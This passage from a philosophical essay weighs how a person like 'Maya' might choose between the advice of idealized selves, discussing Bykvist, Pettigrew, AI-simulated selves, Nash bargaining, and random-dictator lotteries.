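If we ignore Maya's past and give equal weight to her attitudes now and later, research gets (7 + 6)/2 = 6.5 and care gets (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5. So on Pettigrew's view Maya should choose research, while on Bykvist's view care is better for her. Other weights could reverse Pettigrew's answer, and he discusses at length how to set them.

The disagreement may be less deep than it looks. Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life, and he says that his theory doesn't deal with conflicts between her attitudes at different times, which are Pettigrew's main subject. But the present self does make a difference in some of Pettigrew's cases. In one, Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, but she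 will have a different child. Whichever child she has, she will love that one and wouldn't exchange it for the other. Her future attitudes to the two outcomes are equally favourable, so considering only those would give a tie. Pettigrew breaks the tie with her strong present preference for waiting.

Hare's alternative to actualism suggests that Deborah may care about what is better for "her child", whoever that turns out to be. Waiting is better for her child in this sense, even though it isn't better for either of the particular children she might have. Similarly, Maya can want her future self to be happy with her life without yet knowing whether that self will resemble the Scholar or the Carer. This seems sensible, but it is a concern for whoever she becomes, and it doesn't give the Scholar or the Carer a claim to be that person.

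Pettigrew agrees with Bykvist that we should ignore how a possible self would feel about the lives she doesn't lead. He imagines a cafeteria that offers two menus. One starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves you the sorbet. The other starts with a pill that makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then serves you the ice cream. You will prefer the ice cream whichever menu you choose, but you should clearly still choose the menu with the sorbet.

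This is a problem for anyone who wants to divide Maya's life fairly between the Scholar and the Carer as people she might become. In the earlier example, the Carer gave a life of research a utility of 0, and a fair division would have to consider how much worse that is for her than the mixed life. But if Maya does research, she never becomes the Carer, and neither Bykvist nor Pettigrew would count the Carer's opinion of that life. We also can't tell how good the mixed life would be from the 0.7 that each self gave it, because someone who split her time equally between research and looking after others might end up with a third outlook, and her attitude would be the one that mattered. We can still use the Scholar and the Carer as standards for judging all three lives, but then we aren't weighing the grievances of people Maya might have become.

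Both views also require us to compare the strength of attitudes in different lives. Bykvist replies that we do this all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Even without such comparisons, he can say that a life Maya would favour is better than one she would dislike. But she would favour both research and care, so he would need a common unit to say which was better.

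A more serious worry is that it may be too easy to make a life good by changing the person who leads it. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses Richard Arneson's thought experiment about someone who is married to Sam, committed to family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. He can take a pill that will instantly replace these desires with others. If the new desires were easy to satisfy, he might favour his life after the pill more than he now favours his current one, and Bykvist's comparison would then seem to support taking it. Bykvist could reply that he means to count only rational, autonomous and authentic preferences, and that the pill wouldn't produce any. That may be so, but Maya's new preferences would also come from her circumstances, and we would need to say why thirty years among patients is a better source than a pill.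 On Pettigrew's view, the present self can vote against the pill, but the other selves will outvote her if the gain is large enough.

Yudkowsky gave a simpler example in his comment on crazy88's survey. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he didn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him heroin. He thought the AI should instead use his current values to judge the experiences he might have, including the experience of satisfying new desires. This seems better than an average for a choice like this one, but it is less convincing for someone like Maya, whose present values may be the narrowest she will ever have.

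### A self that a machine simulates

One way to find out what the Carer would advise is to simulate her. crazy88 considers having an AI simulate many versions of a person, who would then debate and vote, and notes that the simulations might have to be fairly accurate. An accurate enough simulation might be a moral agent, and whoever created her would then have responsibilities towards her. Philosophers disagree about whether a simulated mind could have experiences. But if a simulated Carer could think, hope and suffer, she would be as actual as Maya, and nobody could dismiss her claims by saying that she doesn't exist.

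An idealized advisor who was conscious would surely have a claim to decent treatment. This makes some familiar objections to ideal advisors much more serious. Sobel worried that an advisor who remembered thousands of lives might go mad, so that we couldn't trust her advice. If she is conscious, driving her mad is also a terrible thing to do to her. crazy88 warns that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing simulated selves at random might lead to "a vote by the mad". Whoever ran the simulation would then have many mad people to look after, as well as bad advice.

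It is also unclear what should happen to the Carer once she has given her advice. A reader of the survey quoted Iain Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which civilizations disagree about this. Some think it harmless to switch off simulated people if they get no warning and feel nothing. Others won't create such people unless they intend to keep them running indefinitely. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid the problem by keeping the AI's model of a person's possible lives abstract, so that the AI wouldn't create people while deciding whether to create them.

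None of this shows that a simulated Carer should have a say over Maya's life. We mustn't torture Maya's sister either, but that doesn't give her sister a say in Maya's career. Suppose one machine produces the Carer's advice by simulating her in full, and another produces exactly the same advice from an abstract model with no experiences. It would be very strange if Maya had to give the advice more weight in the first case. The engineers' choice of method affects whether there is someone they could mistreat, but we learn nothing new from it about how Maya should live. And if simulated selves gained a say simply by existing, anyone who wanted Maya to choose care could give that option more weight by running ten more copies of the Carer.

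The Carer might object that she isn't like a sister. She may remember Maya's childhood and, as far as she can tell, have gone to sleep last night as Maya. From her point of view, the decision is about her own life. This is the best case for giving her a say, and I don't think we should dismiss it. But if it succeeds, two people now share Maya's past, and each has her own future. The Carer might then have a claim to some of what they used to have in common, perhaps even a share of the savings, but not to direct decades that only Maya will live through. She lacks a life of her own, and the obvious remedy is to give her one, in which she can look after as many people as she likes.

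There are exceptions. If the engineers, with Maya's agreement, promised the Carer a vote, that promise gives her a claim to one. If Maya's choice of career will determine whether anyone can afford to keep the simulation running, the Carer has an interest in the choice, like anyone else it affects. But these claims come from things that happen to the Carer, and they would be just as strong if she were an idealized version of somebody else.

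### Why Maya should still consult them

Even if neither the Scholar nor the Carer has any claim on Maya, she has a good reason to find out what they would advise, because she wants her life to go well and they know things she doesn't. crazy88 and a co-author say they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew how their own simulated selves had voted. Most of us would probably feel the same.

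If the Carer knows everything the Scholar knows and still ranks research last, Maya should want to know why. Perhaps she underestimates how lonely she would be in a laboratory, or how much it would bother her to see her grandmother only at Christmas. If she doesn't ask, she is being careless, like someone who signs a contract without reading it. She may suffer for it, but she hasn't wronged the Carer.

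If there is no fact about which self is right, Maya can't expect their advice to settle everything. She may learn that both regard drifting between dull jobs as a waste, and get a much clearer idea of what she would give up by choosing research or care. But listening for this reason doesn't require her to give the two selves equal time. She can spend longer on the Carer if the Carer has more to teach her, and she can stop asking either once she is no longer learning anything.

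## Nash bargaining between idealized selves

The Scholar and the Carer may still disagree after Maya has learned everything they can teach her. If she then wants a compromise, she could borrow a standard method that economists use to predict or recommend an agreement between two people without comparing one person's gains with the other's.

### Bill and Jack

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain by cooperating in more than one way. In his example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Many swaps would leave both better off than keeping what they have.

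Nash argued that two bargainers should choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains, measured from the disagreement point, which is the outcome if they reach no agreement. With the utilities he made up for Bill and Jack, the product is largest when Bill hands over everything except the box and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball too, the gains would be 14 and 4, with a product of 56. If he handed over everything, including the box, they would be 8 and 6, with a product of 48. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would make every product ten times as large and leave the best swap unchanged, so it doesn't matter that Bill's 12 is larger than Jack's 5.

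Nash derived the product from a few conditions on a reasonable agreement, which later writers usually list as four axioms:

1. Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a person's utilities doesn't change the agreement.
2. Pareto optimality: no available alternative is a Pareto improvement on the agreement.
3. Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
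4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that they wouldn't have agreed on makes no difference.

The proof starts with the result that has the largest product of gains, and chooses the units so that each person gains 1 from it. No other available result can have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that result, and otherwise the original one, would have a product above 1. All the available results therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which neither person can gain more than 1 unless the other gains less than 1. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make a gain of 1 each the solution for this larger set. By the fourth axiom, it is also the solution to the original problem.

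*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that we can replace the second axiom with the less demanding condition that both people gain from the agreement, and still get the same solution. Nash also derived his solution another way, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), by modelling the negotiation as a game in which each player chooses a strategy independently. But idealized selves don't negotiate, so anyone who applies the solution to them has to rely on the axioms.

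Nash assumed that the bargainers were highly rational and knew each other's preferences completely. This is rarely true of people, but it is more or less how philosophers define an idealized self, so the theory suits idealized selves better in this respect. It suits them badly when they need to refuse an offer. Bill can keep his book if Jack makes a poor offer, but the Carer owns nothing she could refuse to hand over.

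### Maya's bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapted Nash's solution for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Moral theories take the place of Bill and Jack, and each is weighted by the person's credence in it, or how probable she thinks it is. Nash's symmetry axiom no longer applies, because the theories may have unequal weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt didn't discuss idealized selves, so applying their model to Maya extends it. The mathematics is the same, but her selves' weights aren't probabilities.

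For two selves with utilities u₁ and u₂, disagreement utilities d₁ and d₂, and weights p₁ and p₂, the solution is the option that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

among options that are no worse than disagreement for either self. The options include lotteries between lives. If we add a constant to all of the Scholar's utilities, it disappears when we subtract d₁. If we multiply them all by ten, every option's product goes up by the same factor, 10^p₁, and their order doesn't change. We therefore never need to know whether the Scholar cares more about research than the Carer cares about care.

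Suppose disagreement would give both selves 0 and their weights are equal. Research has a product of 0 because the Carer gains nothing from it, and care has a product of 0 because the other self gains nothing. A coin toss between research and care is worth 0.5 to each self, so its product is 0.5. The mixed life wins with a product of 0.7. Because the selves' positions are interchangeable here, symmetry and Pareto optimality alone would give the same answer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that the mixed life beats every other life and lottery as long as each weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

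If the Scholar's weight is 0.8, she can get something better than the mixed life. Let q be the chance of research in a lottery between research and the mixed life. The Scholar's utility is 0.7 + 0.3q and the Carer's is 0.7(1 − q). The weighted product is largest when q = (0.8 − 0.7)/0.3, so Maya should take a 1/3 chance of research and a 2/3 chance of the mixed life. The product is then about 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the mixed life and 0.69 for a lottery with a 2/3 chance of research.

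At this weight, averaging the selves' utilities would have Maya choose research outright. The Nash solution can't choose research outright if the Carer has any weight and gets 0 from both research and disagreement. Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Logarithms rise steeply near zero, so an extra 0.1 counts for more when it goes to a self who has gained little.

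Doing without a common scale has a drawback. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, points out that the method gives almost no guidance if the person has any credence in a theory on which all options are equally good. Suppose Maya had a third idealized self who thought that every life would suit her equally well. This self could never gain from an agreement, so every product would be 0, even if her weight were only 0.01. Maya could sensibly leave out this self, who doesn't mind what happens. But if this self came to prefer care very slightly, she would count in full, and the formula would treat her preference exactly as it treats a strong one with the same weight.

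Some economists also doubt the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with a condition on how the agreement should respond when more becomes possible for one party. The resulting four axioms give a different solution, on which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In Maya's original case with equal weights, this again selects the mixed life, which gives each self 70% of her maximum. But suppose Maya fails an entrance exam and can no longer choose research. Nash's solution is still the mixed life, since she wasn't going to choose research anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky's is now a lottery with about a 77% chance of the mixed life and a 23% chance of care, because the most the Scholar can get has fallen to 0.7 and each self now gets 77% of her maximum. This may appeal to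 someone who thinks each self has a claim to a proportion of what was possible for her. But it seems odd that losing the option of research, which Maya wouldn't have chosen, should move her further from a research life. Their solution also measures gains from a disagreement point, so it doesn't settle where that point should be.

### Choosing a disagreement point

If Bill and Jack fail to agree, they go home with what they brought, and this is their disagreement point. There is no such fact about the Scholar and the Carer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the same about moral theories, since the bargaining is only a metaphor. They consider several disagreement points, looking for one that makes the whole method give satisfactory answers.

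One possible starting point is each party's worst result, which for Maya means 0 for both selves. Another is the result of a random dictator, a lottery that picks each self with probability equal to its weight and gives Maya the life that self most wants. A third is doing nothing, which for Maya might mean drifting between dull jobs, a life both selves rate at 0. A fourth, which seems natural for idealized selves, is what the actual person would do without the selves' advice. Suppose Maya would otherwise stay on as a laboratory assistant, a life worth 0.6 to the Scholar and 0.1 to the Carer. The table gives the chance of research in the Nash solution for each starting point. The rest of the probability always goes to the mixed life.

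| Result without agreement | Chance of research, equal weights | Chance of research, Scholar at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each self's worst result | 0 | 0.33 |
| Random dictator | 0 | 0.64 |
| Drifting | 0 | 0.33 |
| Laboratory assistant | 0.26 | 0.62 |

When the Scholar's weight is 0.8, using the random dictator as the disagreement point nearly doubles the chance of research, because the weight now counts twice. It sets the disagreement point at 0.8 for the Scholar and 0.2 for the Carer, so the mixed life alone is now worth less to the Scholar than disagreement. It is also the exponent on the Scholar's gains. Someone who chose 0.8 because she thought it was the Scholar's right share of influence might reasonably object to this double counting.

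Using each self's worst result has a different problem, which is that a self can lose out because it detests a life nobody would recommend. Suppose Maya could also make a career of marketing cigarettes. The Scholar thinks this would be no worse for her than care, since neither leaves time for research, but the Carer abhors it and rates it at −3. Nobody would recommend it, because every other life is at least as good by both selves' standards and better by at least one's. But it lowers the Carer's worst result to −3. With equal weights, research now has gains of 1 for the Scholar and 3 for the Carer, while the mixed life has gains of 0.7 and 3.7. The products before taking roots are 3 and 2.59, so the solution moves from the mixed life to research and the Carer loses her share.

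Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar case, in which a charity's grant-maker receives a proposal to inject rats with one randomly chosen chemical after another. They think this proposal should not affect how he chooses among the other applications. To fix the problem, they suggest considering only Pareto-optimal options and using each party's worst result among those. This excludes the cigarette job and makes the mixed life the answer again. The fix is sensible, but it shows how much the answer depends on decisions made before any bargaining.

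Starting from what Maya would do unaided has the advantage that no change would leave either self worse off by its own standards. But her present course may reflect the ignorance that idealization should correct. If she would have chosen research anyway, the starting point is 1 for the Scholar and 0 for the Carer, and no change can help the Carer without hurting the Scholar, so the bargain would endorse research whatever the weights were. If her habits happened to lead toward care instead, the bargain would endorse care for the same reason.

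### Threat advantage

A disagreement point can produce an unfair bargain even when it accurately describes what would happen without a deal. A man who needs cash for tonight's rent will sell his watch for less than he would have asked last week, and a buyer who can walk away will pay less. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's view that the conditions of a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in a society over time. Rawls listed people's "threat advantage", wealth and political power among the things that shouldn't decide their shares. Much earlier, in *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) had similarly imagined people choosing principles when none of them could dominate the others or design the rules to suit his own position.

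The Scholar and the Carer can't threaten anyone, but the formula still favours whichever of them would lose less from disagreement. Suppose the mixed life isn't available and the Scholar's weight is 0.8. If disagreement gives both selves 0, the solution is an 80% chance of research and a 20% chance of care. If disagreement instead leads to a life that the Carer still rates at 0 but the Scholar rates at −5, the solution is care for certain. Compared with disagreement, care is a gain of 5 for the Scholar and 1 for the Carer. Adding a 10% chance of research would raise the Scholar's gain by only 2% and cut the Carer's by 10%. After weighting by 0.8 and 0.2, the Scholar's increase counts for 1.6% and the Carer's loss for 2%, so the loss is larger.

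So the Scholar gets her worst available life, despite having four times the Carer's weight, because she would have suffered more from disagreement. We might expect this result when a desperate seller bargains with a comfortable buyer, but it's hard to see why it would be fair. Dreading an outcome usually strengthens someone's claim to protection from it and doesn't weaken her other claims.

A defender of bargaining can correctly reply that Maya can choose a disagreement point that gives neither self an unfair advantage. This is one attraction of the random dictator, which gives each self a chance of deciding in proportion to her weight. But the result is then fair mainly because the starting point is fair, and Nash's axioms don't establish that it is. Anyone who thinks a weighted lottery is a fair starting point also has some reason to ask whether Maya should simply hold the lottery.

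If the selves are standards of Maya's good and have no claims, it is not unjust to anyone if one of them has a weak bargaining position. But Maya still has no reason to choose between research and care based on what would happen if an imaginary negotiation broke down. The Nash solution may give her a definite answer where her standards gave none, but that answer is only as well justified as her choice of disagreement point.

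### Sharing money or tossing a coin

People who are torn between two causes often want to support both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who has a fixed sum to give away and can't decide how to compare relieving poverty with improving the lives of animals. He divides his credence between a moral theory on which poverty is much the better cause and one on which animal welfare is. If the value of each donation is proportional to its size, averaging the two theories' ratings leads James to give everything to one cause, unless the two happen to tie. Under the Nash solution, with each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, he divides the money in proportion to his credences.

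When each self's utility is proportional to the amount its own cause receives, the Nash solution permits either dividing the money or tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum. Suppose Maya inherits £100,000, and one of her idealized selves favours a research institute while the other favours a hospice. Giving £50,000 to each is worth 0.5 to both selves. Tossing a fair coin for the full £100,000 is also worth 0.5 to both, so the Nash products are identical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people drawn to dividing their donations would be just as content with the coin. They conclude that the Nash solution doesn't really capture what attracts people to compromise.

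They suggest that either the value of each donation isn't proportional to its size, for instance because the hospice's most urgent needs come first, or dividing the money isn't better after all. In the first case, a method that averages could also recommend dividing the money. They also consider the defence that if thousands of donors each tossed a coin, the total would end up divided anyway. But they think we should settle what one uncertain person ought to do before turning to coordination between people. This defence would be especially weak for Maya, since she will have only one career.

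The objection is less damaging to the formula than it may seem. By definition, a self whose utilities are proportional to money is indifferent between half the money for certain and an even chance of all of it, so neither the Scholar nor the Carer can complain about the coin before Maya tosses it. If the coin still seems worse, the reason must be something their utilities leave out, such as a claim to an actual share rather than a chance of one, or Maya's own wish to do something for both causes. The formula can't account for either, because it uses only the selves' utilities.

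The Nash solution is also insensitive to great risks. An action that both selves regard as a gamble between a wonderful life and a terrible one can have the same Nash product as one that both regard as safe. Maya may want to avoid the gamble, but the Nash solution guards only against inequality between the selves.

### Jenny's two choices

The Nash solution can also depend on whether we describe a situation as one decision or two. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality. According to total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. According to common-sense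 morality, killing one is much worse than letting two die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. In each cell below, the utilitarian rating comes first and the common-sense rating second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision among four options, she can find a good trade. She can follow utilitarianism about the money and common-sense morality about the killing, which both theories rate at 9. Measured from the worst rating of −10, both gain 19, and the Nash solution selects this combination.

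The theories rank the two options in each choice in opposite ways. If Jenny makes the choices separately, with equal credence in each theory, the Nash solution to each choice is a fair coin toss. She would then have an even chance of killing someone and an even chance of giving the money to the homeless. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4, and both theories give this lottery an average rating of 0, far below their ratings of the trade.

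Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this a problem of small worlds, by analogy with an old problem in decision theory. A small-world model includes only the choice at hand, while a grand-world model includes other choices too. The grandest model would cover everything the person might ever do, but nobody could work it out. We therefore need smaller models that lead to roughly the same choices as the grand one, and the Nash solution doesn't supply them. Averaging the theories' ratings on a fixed common scale avoids the problem as long as the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others.

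Hänni and Popper (2023) explain this more generally in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, using John Harsanyi's theorem that a rational decision-maker who never goes against the unanimous preferences of several rational parties must maximize some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The Nash solution maximizes such a sum in any single decision, but the weights change from one decision to the next.

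Their example has two decisions, in which the parties have equal bargaining weights and each gets 0 if they disagree. The options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the two parties in the first decision, and (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the second. The Nash solution to each decision is a fair coin toss between the options. In the first decision, the coin toss maximizes a sum that counts both parties' utilities equally, but in the second it maximizes a weighted sum only if the second party's utilities count double. If utilities add up across the decisions, the coin tosses give the first party an expected total of 1.5 and the second party 1. Letting the second party have the first decision and the first party have the second would give the first party 2 and the second party 1, which is a Pareto improvement.

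Hänni and Popper conclude that the Nash solution isn't a rational procedure for a series of decisions. Someone who thinks Maya's good is indeterminate may resist the theorem, because it assumes that Maya ought to have one complete ranking of her options, including a fixed rate of exchange between the Scholar's utilities and the Carer's. The Pareto improvement is harder to dismiss. The Scholar might care mostly about Maya's job and the Carer mostly about how near she lives to her grandmother. If Maya bargained about the job in June and the house in September, she could easily miss an arrangement that both selves preferred.

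### Bargaining against averaging

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider maximizing expected choiceworthiness as the main alternative to bargaining. This means choosing the action with the highest average rating, weighting each theory by the person's credence in it. The method needs a common scale, and the version they compare with bargaining creates one by giving every theory's ratings the same spread, for example by making the gap between the worst and best ratings the same for each theory.

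In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of averaging, because of its indifference between dividing the money and tossing a coin, and because of the problem of small worlds. They thought the most plausible reason to resist this verdict was that the Nash solution is less prone to fanaticism, where a theory that the person thinks almost certainly false controls her decisions because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. They imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but devotes her life to them because there are about 10^19 of them. Multiplying the insect theory's ratings by a billion wouldn't increase its influence on a Nash bargain, though it may still win if the disagreement point is bad enough for the other theories. They repeated the tentative verdict for averaging in the abstract of a later working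 paper, but in the published version of 2024 they leave open which approach is better.

Bargaining compares somewhat better with averaging for idealized selves than it does for moral theories. The case for averaging is strongest when exactly one theory is true, but neither of Maya's selves is the right one. She could still adopt a weighted average as a rule for compromise. But if she equalized the spread of the selves' utilities, she would be deciding to treat their preferences as equally strong, and she would have to defend that decision. The small-worlds problem, one of the two main objections in the draft, applies to her in full, because it requires only that the selves care about some choices more than others.

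### A marketplace

Plant (2022) tentatively favoured bargaining in *Wheeling and dealing*, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend it more fully in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They propose that a person should imagine a representative for each moral theory and give each one a share of her resources in proportion to her credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. The disagreement point is the outcome in which they reach no contract and each spends its own share. This arrangement resembles a market in which the traders already own their goods.

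An example from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows why the representatives might trade. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which she should fund a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, on which she should fund contraception. If each representative spends half of her savings on its favourite cause, the two donations cancel out and the result is worthless on both theories. But malaria nets have some value on both. They suppose that spending everything on nets is worth 3 on each theory. The Nash solution is to do this, because it is better by 3 on each theory than wasting the money.

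When Jane can't divide a choice, the representatives hold a lottery in which each one's chance of winning equals Jane's credence in its theory, and the winner decides. The representatives can still make a contract before the draw. Suppose a flood has trapped 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. On one theory, saving the canaries is worth 20 and saving the giraffes is worth 10. On the other, saving the canaries is worth 5 and saving the giraffes is worth 10. A fair draw has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both shafts unblocked would save some of each, which is worth 16 on the first theory and 8 on the second. Both representatives therefore prefer it to the draw, and it is also the Nash solution.

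Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula without exponents, so the credences count only once, through the shares or tickets. If Maya's selves held tickets at 0.8 and 0.2 and could include lotteries in their contract, the solution would be about a 52% chance of research and a 48% chance of the mixed life. This lies between the 33% and 64% that the weighted formula gave with different starting points.

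Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether a person should actually hold such a lottery. Their example is someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. One of them finds it plausible that she should push him with a probability of 10%, and another finds this "wildly unattractive". They offer an alternative rule, under which she does whatever the bargain makes most probable. Maya would then choose research outright, because the bargain gives it a probability of 52%. The Carer, who would have had an expected utility of about 0.33 from the lottery, would get 0.

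Kaczmarek and colleagues reply to the small-worlds problem by denying that the size of the model is arbitrary. A theory of this kind should help a person decide what to do, so her options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the money together, so she should consider all four combinations and make the trade. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so the largest model is irrelevant. They add that averaging has its own small-worlds problem when it uses equal spreads to create a common scale, which removes some of averaging's advantage.

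This reply works better for choices that arrive together, such as a job and a house in the same week, because Maya can look for a package that suits both selves. It works less well when the choices are years apart. If the Carer gives way about Maya's job now, the fair return might be a decision about retirement that Maya can't make yet. A later bargain that covers only the options then open will ignore the earlier concession. The result also depends on how far ahead Maya can plan. If two women had the same idealized selves and opportunities, the better planner could find trades that the other misses, and the theory would give them different advice.

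A market also requires that someone own what is traded. Many people find it reasonable to divide a donation between charities, and Kaczmarek and colleagues can appeal to this when they give each moral theory a share of the money. It is much less obvious that the Scholar owns 80% of Maya's working life. If she did, Maya would need her agreement to spend more than one day a week caring for people, even though only Maya will do any work.

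## Choosing an idealized self by lottery

Maya could draw lots over her life without anyone owning part of it. She could list the endpoints her different idealizations reach, assign each a probability, draw one and then act on its values. This is the random dictator procedure that served as a possible disagreement point for bargaining, except that Maya would actually hold the draw and keep to the result.

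If the two selves had equal chances, Maya could flip a coin. If the Scholar had a weight of 0.8, Maya could roll a ten-sided die and follow the Scholar on any number from 1 to 8. Either way, Maya takes on the winner's values and uses them to choose a career and to decide questions that nobody thought of on the day of the draw.

For the draw, Maya needs to know only which life each self would put first, not how much either of them likes the mixed life. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the random dictator isn't well defined if the winner has several favourites and the others care which of them Maya gets. The Scholar might rate two laboratories equally, for example, while the Carer prefers the one near Maya's grandmother. An obvious fix is to let the other selves break the tie, which leaves the Scholar no worse off.

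A draw also gives the winning self complete control, and the others can't object afterward. Suppose Greenie has a hundred possible idealized selves with equal chances, and one of them would have her lead a death cult. She then has a 1% chance of leading it, even if the other ninety-nine consider it the worst life she could have.

### A chance in place of a share

Broome gave the best-known reason for drawing lots. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Only one can have it, so the surgeon can't give them equal outcomes unless she throws the kidney away. But she can give them equal chances of getting it. Broome regards an equal chance as a surrogate for satisfying the claim. The loser doesn't get the kidney, but the surgeon has responded to his claim in a way she wouldn't have if she had picked the patient she liked better. She still has to weigh this gain in fairness against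 any disadvantages of the lottery.

Broome treats our approval of lotteries between equal claimants as support for his theory. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects that the theory makes fairness depend only on how well claims are satisfied relative to each other, so it never requires anyone to satisfy the claims themselves. He also examines what justifies a lottery when claims are tied, and contrasts random procedures with contests of skill. Idealized selves could hold a contest, for instance by debating in front of Maya. Unlike a coin toss, though, a debate would reward eloquence, and the better debater needn't have the better claim.

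If the claims are unequal, Broome would make the chances proportional to their strength. A Scholar whose claim was four times as strong as the Carer's would get an 80% chance. Some people find this odd, because the weaker claim would win one time in five when we could satisfy the stronger one. Broome can reply that always satisfying the stronger claim would give the weaker one no weight, although it is a real claim.

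John Taurek began a related dispute in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, David will die unless he gets the whole supply of a drug, and five other people will die unless each gets a fifth of it. Taurek said he would toss a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance of survival. He argued that the five deaths don't add up to a greater loss for anyone, since each person loses only his own life. Many critics would save the five without a draw. Others favour a weighted lottery, in which each of the six gets one ticket. If any of the five wins, the drug can save the other four too, so each of the five has a 5/6 chance of survival and David has 1/6.

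Suppose, similarly, that Maya had six idealized selves with equal weights, and five of them wanted her to choose care. Taurek's method would give research and care an equal chance, while a random dictator would give care a 5/6 chance. Taurek's argument for the coin is hard to apply here because it depends on six people each having a life to lose, and only Maya will live the chosen life. The argument for a weighted lottery is also hard to apply, because it gives five people a better chance than one on the grounds that each of the five has a claim, and it isn't clear that any of Maya's selves has one.

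### Why honest reporting doesn't matter here

Allan Gibbard's 1977 paper *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* contains an argument for the random dictator. He considered procedures in which people report their rankings of the options, and these reports determine each option's probability. A procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can raise her expected utility by reporting a false ranking.

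Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof procedure is a probability mixture of two kinds of procedure: those in which only one person's report affects the outcome, and those in which only two options, fixed in advance, can win. If there are at least three options and we rule out any procedure that might choose an option when everyone prefers another, the only strategy-proof procedure left is the random dictator with fixed chances.

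Nobody gains by lying under random dictatorship, because a false report matters only if the liar wins, and then she gets something she likes less than her real favourite. The Nash solution is more vulnerable to lying. With equal weights, a disagreement point of 0 for both selves and honest reports, Maya's bargain is the mixed life, worth 0.7 to each self. If the Scholar claimed that the mixed life was worth only 0.4 to her, the solution would become a 1/6 chance of research and a 5/6 chance of the mixed life. This would be worth 0.75 to the Scholar by her true standards, and only about 0.58 to the Carer.

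This is a strong reason for people who suspect one another of lying to use a random dictator. It doesn't apply to the Scholar and the Carer, because Maya, or a machine working for her, infers what they would want from facts about her, so they have no opportunity to misreport their preferences. Whoever models the selves could still cheat. A parent who wanted Maya to become a researcher might understate how much the Scholar likes the mixed life. That lie wouldn't affect the outcome under a random dictator, but the parent could just as easily tamper with the list of selves or their chances of being picked.

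### What a draw costs Maya

A fair draw between research and care has an expected value of 0.5 for each self, while the mixed life is worth 0.7 to each for certain, so before the draw both would prefer the mixed life. Random dictatorship picks one self at random and follows its first choice, so a life that every self ranks a close second can never win.

Unequal chances don't solve the problem. If the Scholar has an 80% chance, the draw is worth 0.8 to her, so she will no longer give it up for the mixed life. But a lottery with a 1/3 chance of research and a 2/3 chance of the mixed life would also be worth 0.8 to her, and it would raise the Carer's expected utility from 0.2 to about 0.47. The Nash solution selected this same lottery at these weights when disagreement was worth 0 to both selves.

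The draw would look much better if there were no mixed life. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two parties rank two options in opposite ways, and the disagreement point is each party's worst result, the Nash solution is the same as the random dictator. A lottery is therefore a reasonable choice when no compromise is available, but when one is, Maya is worse off for ignoring it.

Fairness also favors the mixed life over the draw. Broome recommends a chance as a substitute when people can't share a good, but the two selves can share Maya's time. If we are willing to compare their scales, the mixed life treats them more equally, because it gives each of them 0.7, whereas the draw leaves one with 1 and the other with 0. Even someone who thinks the selves are claimants should therefore prefer the mixed life.

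Maya should look for compromises before she tosses the coin, because the selves will no longer agree on one afterwards. If research wins the toss, switching to the mixed life would leave the Scholar 0.3 worse off.

### One draw or several

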